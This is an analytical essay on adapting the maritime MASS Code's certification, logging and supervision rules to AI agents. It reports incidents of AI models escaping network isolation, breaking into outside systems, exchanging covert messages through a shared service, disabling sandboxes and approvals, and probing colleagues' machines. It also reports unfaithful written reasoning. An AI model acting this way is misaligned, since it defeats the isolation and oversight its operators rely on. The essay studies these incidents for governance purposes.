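One agent's authority contains another's if it is at least as permissive in every respect. Many pairs of agents can't be ranked this way. If one agent may pay bills with approval but can't delegate, and another may delegate but can't pay bills, neither agent's authority contains the other's. Assigning each agent a single level would still rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

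Shajari's other idea is that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence behind it stops applying. For example, tests showing that a trading agent performs well in normal markets don't justify letting it trade freely in a severely disrupted one. During the disruption, the system could lower the agent's limits, require approval for each trade or restrict it to recommendations. The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If an order is approved under version 41 and is still queued when version 42 takes effect, the system rejects it until somebody authorises it again.

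An autonomy certificate, by contrast, is renewed when the agent or its environment changes, and a market crash might not count as either. But Shajari tested the system only in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The system also has to detect that conditions have changed, and ships have the same difficulty detecting the edge of their design domain.

### How independently agents work in practice

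The best measurements of autonomy in use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical turn, meaning the time the agent works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

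The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is good evidence for Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy and capability can vary separately.

Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped checking every step and instead intervened when something went wrong.

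In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, though some of those may have been simulated. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably below 73%. The measured share was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest ones.

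Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its data do show experienced users choosing a different kind of supervision.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average. The typical figure was about five for novices and about 12 for experts.

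These data come from one company and mostly from programming, where people can easily check results by running the code. The later study ends in April 2026, and newer agents probably work longer.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers more products in less depth. It applies the five levels to 30 agents, using public information without running tests. Most of the agents span several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4, and agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people typically had AI help at levels 1 and 2 while designing agents, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them, although an off switch is the one control that level 5 requires.

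### Do the levels repeat the ships' mistake?

IMO's degrees mixed where the crew was with who made the decisions. Feng and colleagues avoid a similar mistake by leaving capability and tools out of their levels. But the user's role also combines separate things: who plans, who does the work and whether the user can step in. In a typical Claude Code session, the user is close to an operator during planning and close to an approver or observer during execution, so an average of the two would not describe either phase.

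The top of the scale has a related flaw, because level 5 combines two different properties. The agent needs no help from its user, and the user has no way to intervene except the off switch. An agent that never asks for anything but lets its user interrupt and redirect it at any time fits neither level 4 nor level 5, and experienced users seem to want an agent much like that.

Some frameworks also use the levels to measure danger, though Feng and colleagues did not design them to be its only measure. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. If that rule were applied alone, the unsupervised calculator would need stricter controls than an agent that can empty a bank account after one approval.

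Feng and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. Their certificate gives the maximum level of autonomy for one configuration in one environment, so it doesn't matter that the agent often works below it. They treat agency as separate from autonomy, so another document could cover what the agent's tools can do. A single number is also easy for other developers and agents to read.

This answers the objection about tools, but not the one about approvals. Suppose one bookkeeping agent asks before every payment and another asks only before payments above £10,000. Both are at level 4, but their owners face very different risks. To tell them apart, the certificate would have to list the actions that need approval, and that list would be more useful than the level.

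Some practitioners already keep such a list. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) has security teams decide on one kind of action at a time and record the decisions in a table. Each row covers one workflow and shows its level of autonomy, who is accountable for it and when the permission expires. Levels work better this way because the bookkeeping agent could have a low level for payments and a high one for editing files.

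## Which parts of the ship code could be used for AI agents?

A regulator could use most of the Code's instruments for AI agents, and AI companies already have rough counterparts to several of them. For example, a limit on where a ship may sail would become a limit on which computers an agent can reach. The instruments that transfer badly are the ones that depend on knowing where the software is competent or why it made a decision, and these are difficult to apply to ships too.

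### Functions, phases and supervisors

The MASS Record has a row for each function in each phase of a voyage, showing who performs it and who supervises it. For an agent, the phases would be the stages of a job. These matter because the same action can do more harm at one stage than at another. Deleting a customer list from a test copy is harmless, but deleting it from the live system could close the business for a day. Zeltser already recommends a similar table to security teams, with a row for each workflow.

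The ship's form also shows whether each person is on board or ashore. For an AI agent, the column would still be useful if it recorded each person's access to the agent instead. A supervisor who can cancel the agent's passwords has much more control than one who only receives a weekly log, wherever the two work.

### Limits on tools, data, money and time

Most of the limits in a ship's operational envelope have a plausible counterpart.

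| Limit on a ship | Counterpart for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor between two ports | Systems and data it can reach | The test copy, but no customer records |
| Top speed | Spending and actions per minute | £50 a day |
| Time at sea without a crew | Length of a job without a person checking it | Four hours |
| Number of other ships nearby | Other agents or people changing the same files | No more than two |
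| Lower speed when cameras fail | Tighter limits when a safeguard is down | Read-only access if monitoring stops |

An agent's limits are easier to enforce than a ship's. A company can withhold a password or block a network connection, and this works even if the agent has not noticed the limit, whereas a shipowner cannot keep the wind below 20 metres per second. In the trading system built by Shajari, any consequential action that is not on the permitted list fails by default. New test evidence can restore authority that an agent has lost.

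The length of an agent's jobs deserves as much attention as its tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent takes an unauthorised shortcut once in 500 steps on average, a 50-step job has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a 2,000-step job about 98%. An agent that did well in tests on short jobs could therefore be almost certain to misbehave on a long one, even with the same tools and error rate.

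A limit also works only if the barrier enforcing it holds. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into some of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages by leaving files on an internal service that supplied software components. They also reached the internet through this service.

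The ship equivalent would be several safety systems that all depend on one radar. OpenAI now puts three barriers around research models: a sandbox that restricts their permissions, a virtual machine that separates each job from the computer it runs on, and a block on internet traffic for the whole group of computers. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers. An agent's Record should probably list the services it shares with other agents, as well as its tools.

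### Stopping without doing damage

An AI agent's fallback state can often be to do nothing, whereas a ship that did nothing in a current would drift. But the systems the agent was changing keep running after it pauses. If an agent pauses halfway through converting 60,000 customer records to a new format, a billing program that reads only the new format will fail for half the customers. In that case the agent should finish or undo the current batch before it stops. The Code suits this well, because under paragraph 8.4.2 the owner should define in advance how the ship enters and leaves each fallback state, and be able to test both.

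OpenAI has built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop acts on the system that generates the output, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include an off switch. If the Control Room fails, the output of the most advanced research models also stops. Øie recommended this kind of separate trigger for ships, but chapter 8 of the Code leaves it out.

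The 35-second delay occurs because the system briefly stores permission checks. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. An agent that acts every two seconds would take about 17 more actions before it stopped. Usually none of them would matter much, but a single action can delete a database.

People can take far longer to decide to stop an AI agent than it takes to stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a search task in training found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS) settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the job stopped. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

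On a ship, leaving the operational envelope should trigger the fallback state automatically. OpenAI now does the same for clear breaches, automatically stopping a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. People still have to judge unclear cases, and a partial fallback gives them time to think while useful work continues. In Shajari's system, for example, an agent can be restricted to making recommendations for an hour, much as a ship slows to 8 knots in fog.

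### Provisional certificates and staged release

A provisional certificate lets a ship sail during testing, for a set period and in a set area, with extra protection. The nearest counterpart for AI is staged release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards.

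OpenAI uses different protections at each stage. It keeps research models isolated and constantly monitored because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm. When employees start to use a model, OpenAI replaces isolation with alignment, monitoring, and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Once a model is public, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users after the event. For its most capable models, it also has outsiders run tests before release.

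Employee use is the stage most like a provisional certificate. However, a flag State can keep a ship on trial in quiet water, whereas employee use puts a model in some of the most sensitive places it will ever work. According to 日本時事新聞, a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's internal chat, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. A closer copy of the ship rule would start with one team and systems the company could do without.

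Even so, OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that a trial stage is worth having. OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitoring system. To check the system, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity.

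That check is weaker than it sounds, because the safeguards came partly from the same failures that the company then replayed, so they were likely to do well. The label "low severity" is also debatable. In one missed case, the model started a second copy of OpenAI's coding agent with approvals and the sandbox switched off, though it could have done the same job with them on. In another, it found that a computing resource was missing, began exploring other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to log in to some that belonged to other employees. A ship that strayed from its corridor without hitting anything would still have left its envelope, and its owner would have to explain why.

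The paperwork for a trial of AI agents is at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of the most advanced models by trial and error. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Approval under the Code is easier in this respect, because a ship's owner doesn't usually expect a new version of its software to be able to do things that nobody foresaw.

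OpenAI also runs its own reviews, whereas a flag State is separate from the shipowner. An internal safety group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These organisations are the closest equivalent to ship surveyors that an AI company has admitted so far.

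### A new survey after a change

Surveyors inspect a ship again after major modifications, but agents change more often and in more ways. Shajari lists changes to the model, prompt, tools, configuration, memory, learned skills, helper agents and surrounding software, any of which could undermine the evidence that justified the agent's authority. An agent that writes notes to itself as it works changes its own memory many times a day, and nobody could re-certify it each time.

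It makes more sense to choose the check based on what changed. A new tool or password changes the envelope, so a person should review that entry before the agent gets access. A new model could change everything, so all the tests should run again. A small edit to the prompt might need only a short set of tests. Memory is perhaps best treated as a condition that varies during normal operation, as weather does for a ship, with a rule for wiping or inspecting it at intervals.

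Shajari's method helps by recording which evidence supports each permission. If an agent may read and release code, and only the permission to release depends on tests of the old model, replacing the model would suspend only that permission. Paragraph 6.4.2 of the ship code follows the same logic, as it requires the applicant to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

The EU AI Act deals with a similar problem for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider described at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This could work well for agents, because a developer could list the updates it expects and the tests each must pass. The Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has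 moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for most of those uses.

AI companies also review their models periodically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including after deployment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. These reports cover the model, but a customer who gives it a password and a payment tool has built a different agent, which also needs a survey.

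Retesting an agent is much faster than retesting a ship. Thorough sea trials of a single kind of failure can take months. If a trial of an agent takes ten minutes and 100 trials run at once, 3,000 trials take five hours. A certifier could therefore require full retesting after every change of model, which a flag State could not reasonably require after every update to a ship.

### Keeping a record of what the software did

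Section 9.10 of the Code has six provisions on logging. Systems should log enough to support the analysis of performance, failures and incidents. The ship should store the data electronically for a predetermined period of at least 30 days. Data on board should survive an accident, and investigators should be able to retrieve it. The log should be detailed enough to restore "a complete record" of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decision-making. The flag State and accident investigators can get the data on request. Every MASS should carry a voyage data recorder, the marine equivalent of an aircraft's black box, as SOLAS prescribes.

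The 30-day minimum probably comes from that recorder, since IMO's standard for ordinary ships already sets 30 days for its long-term storage. Thirty days makes some sense at sea, where radar and video fill disks quickly and people usually notice a collision. For agents it is much too short. An agent that makes 2,000 tool calls a day, with five kilobytes of text each, produces 10 megabytes a day, or less than two gigabytes in six months. Software mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. If an agent introduces a security flaw in March and somebody exploits it in June, a 30-day log will no longer show how the flaw got there. The company should keep the log for as long as the agent's work is in use.

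The code's requirement for a complete record would work well for AI agents, because nearly everything an agent receives and does passes through a computer as text. The log should include the instructions, the documents the agent read, each tool call and its result, each approval and who gave it, and the model version. It has to store the model's outputs as well as its inputs, because the same input can lead to a different action on a second run.

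The agent must also be unable to alter or delete the log. The Code's chapter on remote operations calls for "tamper-proof storage" at the centre ashore, but section 9.10 has no such requirement for the ship, perhaps because nobody expects navigation software to edit its own records. An agent with access to a company's files could delete its log by accident, for instance while clearing old files to save space.

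The Code requires a fuller log than the EU AI Act does, but for a much shorter time. Under the Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The events need only be those relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. An agent's certificate could require a log as complete as the Code's, kept for at least the Act's six months. Many agents need such a rule because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk. One that maintains a shop's website, for example, would not normally count.

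### Eight principles for software

Chapter 10 applies to all software that supports the ship's autonomous or remote functions. Its principles contain little that is specific to ships, so they can be compared directly with agents.

| Principle | What it asks of the software | How an AI agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | A well-defined design domain, and no use outside the concept of operations | Permitted uses are easy to state, the design domain is not |
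| Reliability | Testing throughout its life | Well, since tests are cheap to repeat |
| Safety and security | Identified and reduced risks, including cyberattacks | Poorly in part, because text the agent reads can contain an attacker's instructions |
| Transparency and explainability | Explainable at all stages and for all decisions | Badly, if taken literally |
| Accountability | Traceable to those who develop, deploy or operate it | Well, though several companies may share the responsibility |
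| Robustness | Consistent performance in varied circumstances | Unevenly, since one request can lead to different actions |
| Controllability | People can understand it, check it and override it in time | Well for one agent, less well for many |
| Unintended bias | Design that prevents it | Hard to judge, because the Code gives no method |

The explainability principle in paragraph 10.4 is the hardest. Its first sentence covers "all decision-making processes", with no exception for software that learns from examples. Suppose a ship's camera system mistakes a trawler for an ordinary cargo ship. The supplier can produce the image, the system's confidence score and the test results, but may be unable to give a reason that a sailor would recognise, because the answer depends on millions of numbers that training adjusted together.

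The next sentence, which is easier to satisfy, says that transparency should ensure that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. The wording closely follows the "traceable" principle that the US Department of Defense adopted for military AI in 2020. A supplier can meet this requirement with good documents and training, without explaining any single decision. Flag States will probably rely on this second sentence, because a strict reading of the first would keep most modern camera systems off autonomous ships.

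Agents have an advantage over the camera because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't, and OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor. But a written reason may not be the real one. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints to the answers in test questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a certifier should still check an agent's explanation against the log.

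The EU AI Act sets a more attainable standard. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank can give this explanation for a refused loan even if nobody understands every calculation inside the model. The equivalent for agents would be to show, for each consequential action, what the agent had read, which permission covered the action, which checks the action had passed and who approved it.

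### How many agents can one person supervise?

The Code certifies a remote operations centre separately for each ship it operates, and suggests reviewing the approval if a second ship joins the first. The EU AI Act has no such rule. It requires high-risk systems to let people understand their limits, override them, stop them, and stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much. Organisations must assign this oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, but these requirements would still allow one person to supervise 50 systems.

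Shajari points out that professional judgement, supervision and the fear of losing a job restrain employees even when their permissions would let them do something harmful. Some workplace controls translate into software. For example, the separation of duties between two clerks becomes an independent approval. Others, such as professional responsibility, have no straightforward equivalent, and the person supervising the agent has to make up for their absence.

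Recent evidence on how well people supervise AI agents is discouraging, though incomplete. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but people who approve nearly every request can easily stop reading them. That tedium may be one reason experienced users approve less and interrupt more.

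Few measurements seem to exist of how many agents one person can supervise well, but arithmetic gives an upper limit. If each agent asks for approval every 15 minutes and a careful check takes two minutes, each agent takes up eight minutes of the supervisor's hour. Seven agents take up 56 minutes, and an eighth makes it impossible to check every request carefully. On ships, an overloaded operator leaves an alarm unanswered, and the system can record that. An overloaded approver of agent requests clicks faster and still approves every one, so the system has no missed response to record.

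Software can filter the requests. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to use a tool called Auto-Review, which refers operations that might be dangerous to the user. Suppose agents make 2,000 requests, of which ten are harmful, and the filter refers 200 to a person, including nine of the harmful ones. The person now sees a harmful request about once in 22 instead of once in 200, which should make it easier to stay attentive. But one harmful request goes through without any human seeing it. The filter is therefore worthwhile if a bored person reviewing all 2,000 requests would have missed two of the harmful ones, but not if a careful person would have missed none.

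A certifier could borrow the Code's approach by naming the supervising team in the agent's certificate, along with the maximum number of agents that team may supervise at once. Exceeding that number would trigger a review. To set the limit, the certifier could mix planted harmful requests with real ones and count how many of the planted requests the team approves. Approving a planted request would have no effect. This test is similar to an unannounced takeover drill but costs much less.

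Some work far exceeds such limits. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on a hard mathematical problem, and it cites projects on that scale as one reason for its strict controls on research. Nobody can check that many agents one at a time, so people can only supervise the software that supervises them, and the certificate would have to cover that software as well. The Code allows this because its definition of an agent includes supervising programs, provided that one human remains responsible for the whole.

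### A completed Record for a software agent

Suppose a company of 40 people runs a hotel booking system and uses an AI agent to maintain the software. The agent works in three phases. It reads the code and customers' complaints, edits a test copy, and then releases the new version to users. The main table of its Record might look like this.

| Phase | Function | Mode | Performed by, and with what access | Supervised by |
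|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finding the cause of a fault | Autonomous | Agent, read-only | Nobody at the time; an engineer samples the log weekly |
| Editing | Ordinary changes and tests | Autonomous | Agent, test copy only | Monitoring software, which alerts the duty engineer |
| Editing | Changes to login or payment code | Directed by a person | Engineer, with suggestions from the agent | A second engineer |
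| Releasing | Approving a release | By hand | Duty engineer | Head of engineering |
| Releasing | Sending the new version to users | Autonomous | Agent, through the release tool | Duty engineer |
| Releasing | Restoring the old version | Autonomous | The release tool, which the agent cannot change | Duty engineer |

The agent would probably be at level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, since a person approves its consequential actions. The level would not reflect the second engineer for payment code or the separate tool that can undo a release, though a customer might care more about those than about the level.

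The remaining entries vary a good deal in difficulty.

| Part of the Record | Entry for this agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Particulars | Owner; versions of the model, prompt and tools | Easy |
| Scope of work | Fixes faults and updates components | Vague |
| Limits on access, money and time | No customer data; £50 a day; four hours a job; releases from Monday to Thursday, 9 am to 3 pm | Easy |
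| Limits on competence | Code similar to the code in its tests | Impossible |
| Fallback before release | Stop, discard the test copy, tell the duty engineer | Easy |
| Fallback after release | Restore the old version | Vague |
| Contingency plan | Close online booking; hotels take bookings by phone | Easy |
| Survey requirements | Repeat 500 past repairs after a change of model | Vague |
| Deviations from other rules | A complete list | Impossible |
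| Approved supervisors | The company's engineers, for up to four agents | Easy |

The scope of work becomes unclear if updating a component requires the agent to rewrite a third of the program. The company could add numerical limits, such as no more than 300 changed lines in ten files. These would prevent the large rewrite, but a single changed line could still delete every booking. The separate row for login and payment code is more useful because it depends on what the code does, not how much of it changes.

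As with the ship's camera, no one can write down where the model's ability ends, so the company has to rely on warning signs. The agent could stop if its tests fail three times in a row, if it keeps undoing its own changes, or if it meets a programming language it was never tested on. These signs help detect an agent that is struggling, but they miss one that is confidently wrong, just as a camera can misidentify an object as a cargo ship with high confidence.

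Restoring the old version is easy only in the first few minutes after a release. After that, the agent's version may have emailed the wrong dates to 200 guests, and nobody can recall those emails. It may also have saved new bookings in a form that the old version can't read. The Record could prevent the booking problem by requiring every release to keep both forms for a week. The best protection against the email problem is to release the new version to only 1% of users at first, as with a provisional certificate.

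The trial then has to last long enough to reveal faults. If the company takes 20,000 bookings a day, 1% is 200 a day. Suppose the new version spoils one booking in 50. After three hours and about 25 bookings, there is still a 60% chance that the fault has not appeared. After a full day, the chance is about 2%. An engineer who approves the release at 9 am and widens it to everyone at noon learns little from the trial.

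A company cannot complete the list of deviations for an agent that maintains booking software, because no treaty sets out what a person doing that job must do. A shipowner can go through SOLAS, STCW and COLREG and find each rule that assumes a sailor. The company can still list the particular rules that apply to it. For example, the payment card industry's security standard requires someone other than the author to carry out any manual review of code before release. If the duty engineer told the agent what to write and then approved the result, it is not obvious whether the engineer is the reviewer or the author.

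## Where does treating an AI agent like a ship fail?

The hotel company could fill in most of its Record because the example had one agent, one owner and one version of the software. The MASS Code depends on the same conditions. A surveyor must be able to inspect one bounded thing with an identification number that will be much the same a year later, as a ship nearly always is. An AI agent may have no clear boundary, may run as thousands of copies at once, and may change several times before the surveyor returns.

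### What the certificate would be attached to

A ship keeps its IMO number for life, even if its name, owner or flag changes. If a shipyard cuts the ship in two and welds in a longer middle section, the number stays with the part of the hull that encloses the machinery space. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes clear which ship a certificate refers to.

AI agents have no such rule. *AI Identity* (2026) separates three things people might mean by "the agent". The model is the trained artefact, which stays the same until its developer retrains it. The agent itself is a model with particular instructions and tools, and it may last for only one session or task. A workload is one running copy, and a single configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. A certificate could apply to any of these, or to a whole deployment in one company's systems.

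| Unit | What a certifier could check | What the certificate would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its behaviour in the developer's tests | The tools and passwords that each customer gives it |
| The configured agent | Its instructions and tools | Where it runs, and who answers for it |
| One running copy | Exactly what is acting now | Nearly everything, if the copy finishes before anyone can inspect it |
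| The deployment | Model, tools, access, surroundings and owner together | The same flaw in other companies' deployments |

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) choose the deployment, which seems the best of the four units. Hsu used to run the US agency that supervises national banks. The draft proposes a standard document, the Profile, for each agent that a financial firm uses. The Profile identifies the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and when this configuration was in force. An agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts, so a vendor's tests can support a Profile but can't replace it. The hotel company's Record was a document of this kind.

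Treating an AI agent like a ship doesn't settle what to do about the other AI systems it starts or consults. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI model speed up a slow home internet connection. The model starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies, some of which shut down when they finish. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The paper separates two questions that the investigators face. One concerns "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible human. The other concerns "thick" identity, which identifies which AI systems share a stable set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. On the second question, the 17 copies might count as one agent or as 17.

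A certificate probably doesn't need to settle whether an agent's helper is a separate agent. A cargo ship's certificates cover its lifeboats as equipment, and nobody has to decide whether a launched lifeboat is a separate ship. An agent's certificate could likewise treat helpers as equipment of the deployment that starts them, with a maximum number and no more access than that deployment has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the credentials this would take, which would establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. An uncertified copy then couldn't log in to any system that checks these credentials, but it could still get into one that doesn't, such as a neighbour's router that still has its factory password.

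### One flaw in every copy

Suppose 100 ships each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw in their navigation software. If the flaws are independent, on average one ship will be flawed, and the chance that ten or more are is less than one in a million. If all 100 ships run the same software, there is a 1% chance that every ship has the flaw. The average number of flawed ships is the same, but with shared software a single fog bank could lead dozens of ships to make the same mistake.

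Shipping has already had a mild version of this. In a 2010 circular, the IMO warned of operating anomalies in some makes of electronic chart display, which many ships use in place of paper charts. The International Hydrographic Organization then issued a small set of test charts that any crew could load to check whether its display worked properly.

The Code does little about shared software because it certifies each ship separately. If a surveyor finds a fault in one ship's collision-avoidance program, chapter 5 doesn't call for the flag State to check other ships that run the same program. The chapter does call for a review of a remote operations centre's other certificates when one lapses. In the binding version of the Code, IMO could extend this kind of review to software, using a register of which ships run which program.

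It is normal to copy agents. Hsu and colleagues report that the bank BNY has 20,000 employees building agents on one internal platform. If the platform's standard template gives agents too much access, every agent built from it has the fault, but no individual Profile shows it. They propose a separate Profile for the platform that limits what any agent built there can do. Each agent's Profile refers to the platform's, and a single breach of the limit voids them all. The platform must also record which agents depend on which components, so that a faulty tool affects only the Profiles that rely on it.

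This is better than anything in the ship code, but it makes stopping disruptive. If a flag State suspended autonomous navigation on every ship with a faulty program, crewless ships would all have to enter their fallback states on the same day, and some would head for the same anchorages. A bank that voids 5,000 Profiles at once has to find people to do the agents' work. A certifier could ask the owner to show in advance that the business can run for a few days without the agents.

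Buying the checking software from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the right answer. The problem was worse among larger models and models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that choosing models whose answers differ in meaning doesn't by itself reduce the failures they share.

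Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one job out of 100, and a second model that checks its work misses one mistake in 100. If their errors are independent, one job in 10,000 ends with an uncaught mistake. If the two models have enough weaknesses in common that the checker misses a fifth of the agent's mistakes, the figure is one in 500. A certifier should therefore measure how often the checker misses this agent's mistakes, and shouldn't assume that their errors are independent because the models are from different brands.

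### Agents that are safe only by themselves

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe as a pair. In the proof, a system is unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a forbidden list. Suppose one agent only sends numbers to other agents, and a second requests a forbidden program only if it receives the number 7 from another agent. Each is safe alone, but the pair is unsafe if the first agent ever sends the second a 7.

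For agents of limited size, running the whole system for long enough shows whether it is safe, but the maximum number of steps required grows exponentially with the number of agents. If testing one agent takes at most 1,000 steps, testing three may take a billion.

Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Each agent's certificate would describe a modest function, but the chain as a whole can move a customer's money. Hsu and colleagues would give the group its own Profile, which records who may delegate what to whom, and would test the agents together.

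This worry is more than theoretical. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part together in the break-in at Hugging Face.

An agent's behaviour may also depend on which other agents are around it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated town for 15 days and let them vote on its rules. They ran five towns with identical roles and starting conditions. Four used a single model each, and the fifth mixed models from different companies. One town developed stable government, and the population of another died out. The same models behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety analysis should assess the deployed system as a whole, including the other agents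 and the environment. The evidence is thin, because one town per condition can't separate the effect of the mixture from luck, and the researchers work for a company that develops agents. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on tests in which an agent meets only copies of itself.

Testing the group of agents together works if one organisation controls it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have. In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent. In the next, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole. In the last, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. At each step, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the necessary controls itself, so a certificate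 that covers only its own agents covers less of the risk.

Ship certificates don't cover traffic. Two certified ships can still collide, and IMO addresses that through COLREG, which lets each ship predict what the other will do. Agents from different companies have no comparable rules. A marketplace where agents trade could require, for instance, that an agent never treat another agent's message as a person's approval, and that if two agents keep undoing each other's changes, the one that arrived second stop. An agent's certificate could then cover compliance with those rules, much as a MASS has to comply with COLREG.

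### Certificates that outlast the software

A MASS certificate can run for up to five years, with annual surveys. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, Google DeepMind would release about 30 models between one annual survey and the next.

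An owner doesn't have to adopt each new model. The hotel company can keep its agent on the old model while an assessor tests the new one, provided the supplier still offers the old one. Its certificate then stays valid, but its agent is always slightly out of date. That matters little for updating a booking page, but more for defending it, since attackers can switch to a new model on the day it comes out.

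Changes that the owner doesn't know about are harder to deal with. A supplier may alter the model without changing the product's name, or a tool the agent uses may gain new powers. The Singapore Consensus calls for model developers to signal material changes, such as extra training or new capabilities, so that the agent's credentials can be renewed. Ship surveys also rely on somebody reporting a major change, but a shipowner would almost certainly know about a new engine.

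Each Profile under the scheme by Hsu and colleagues has a validity period, but it ends early if certain things change, including a new kind of work, more consequential actions, the removal of a critical control, new paths for delegation, or a new model that could alter the tested behaviour. They also mention the opposite rule, under which a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless somebody confirms it with fresh evidence. This rule looks better for agents, because the Profile would lapse even if the owner missed a silent update. But a bank with 500 agents and a 30-day limit would have to renew about 17 Profiles a day, so nearly all the testing would have to be automatic.

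### Models that recognise a test

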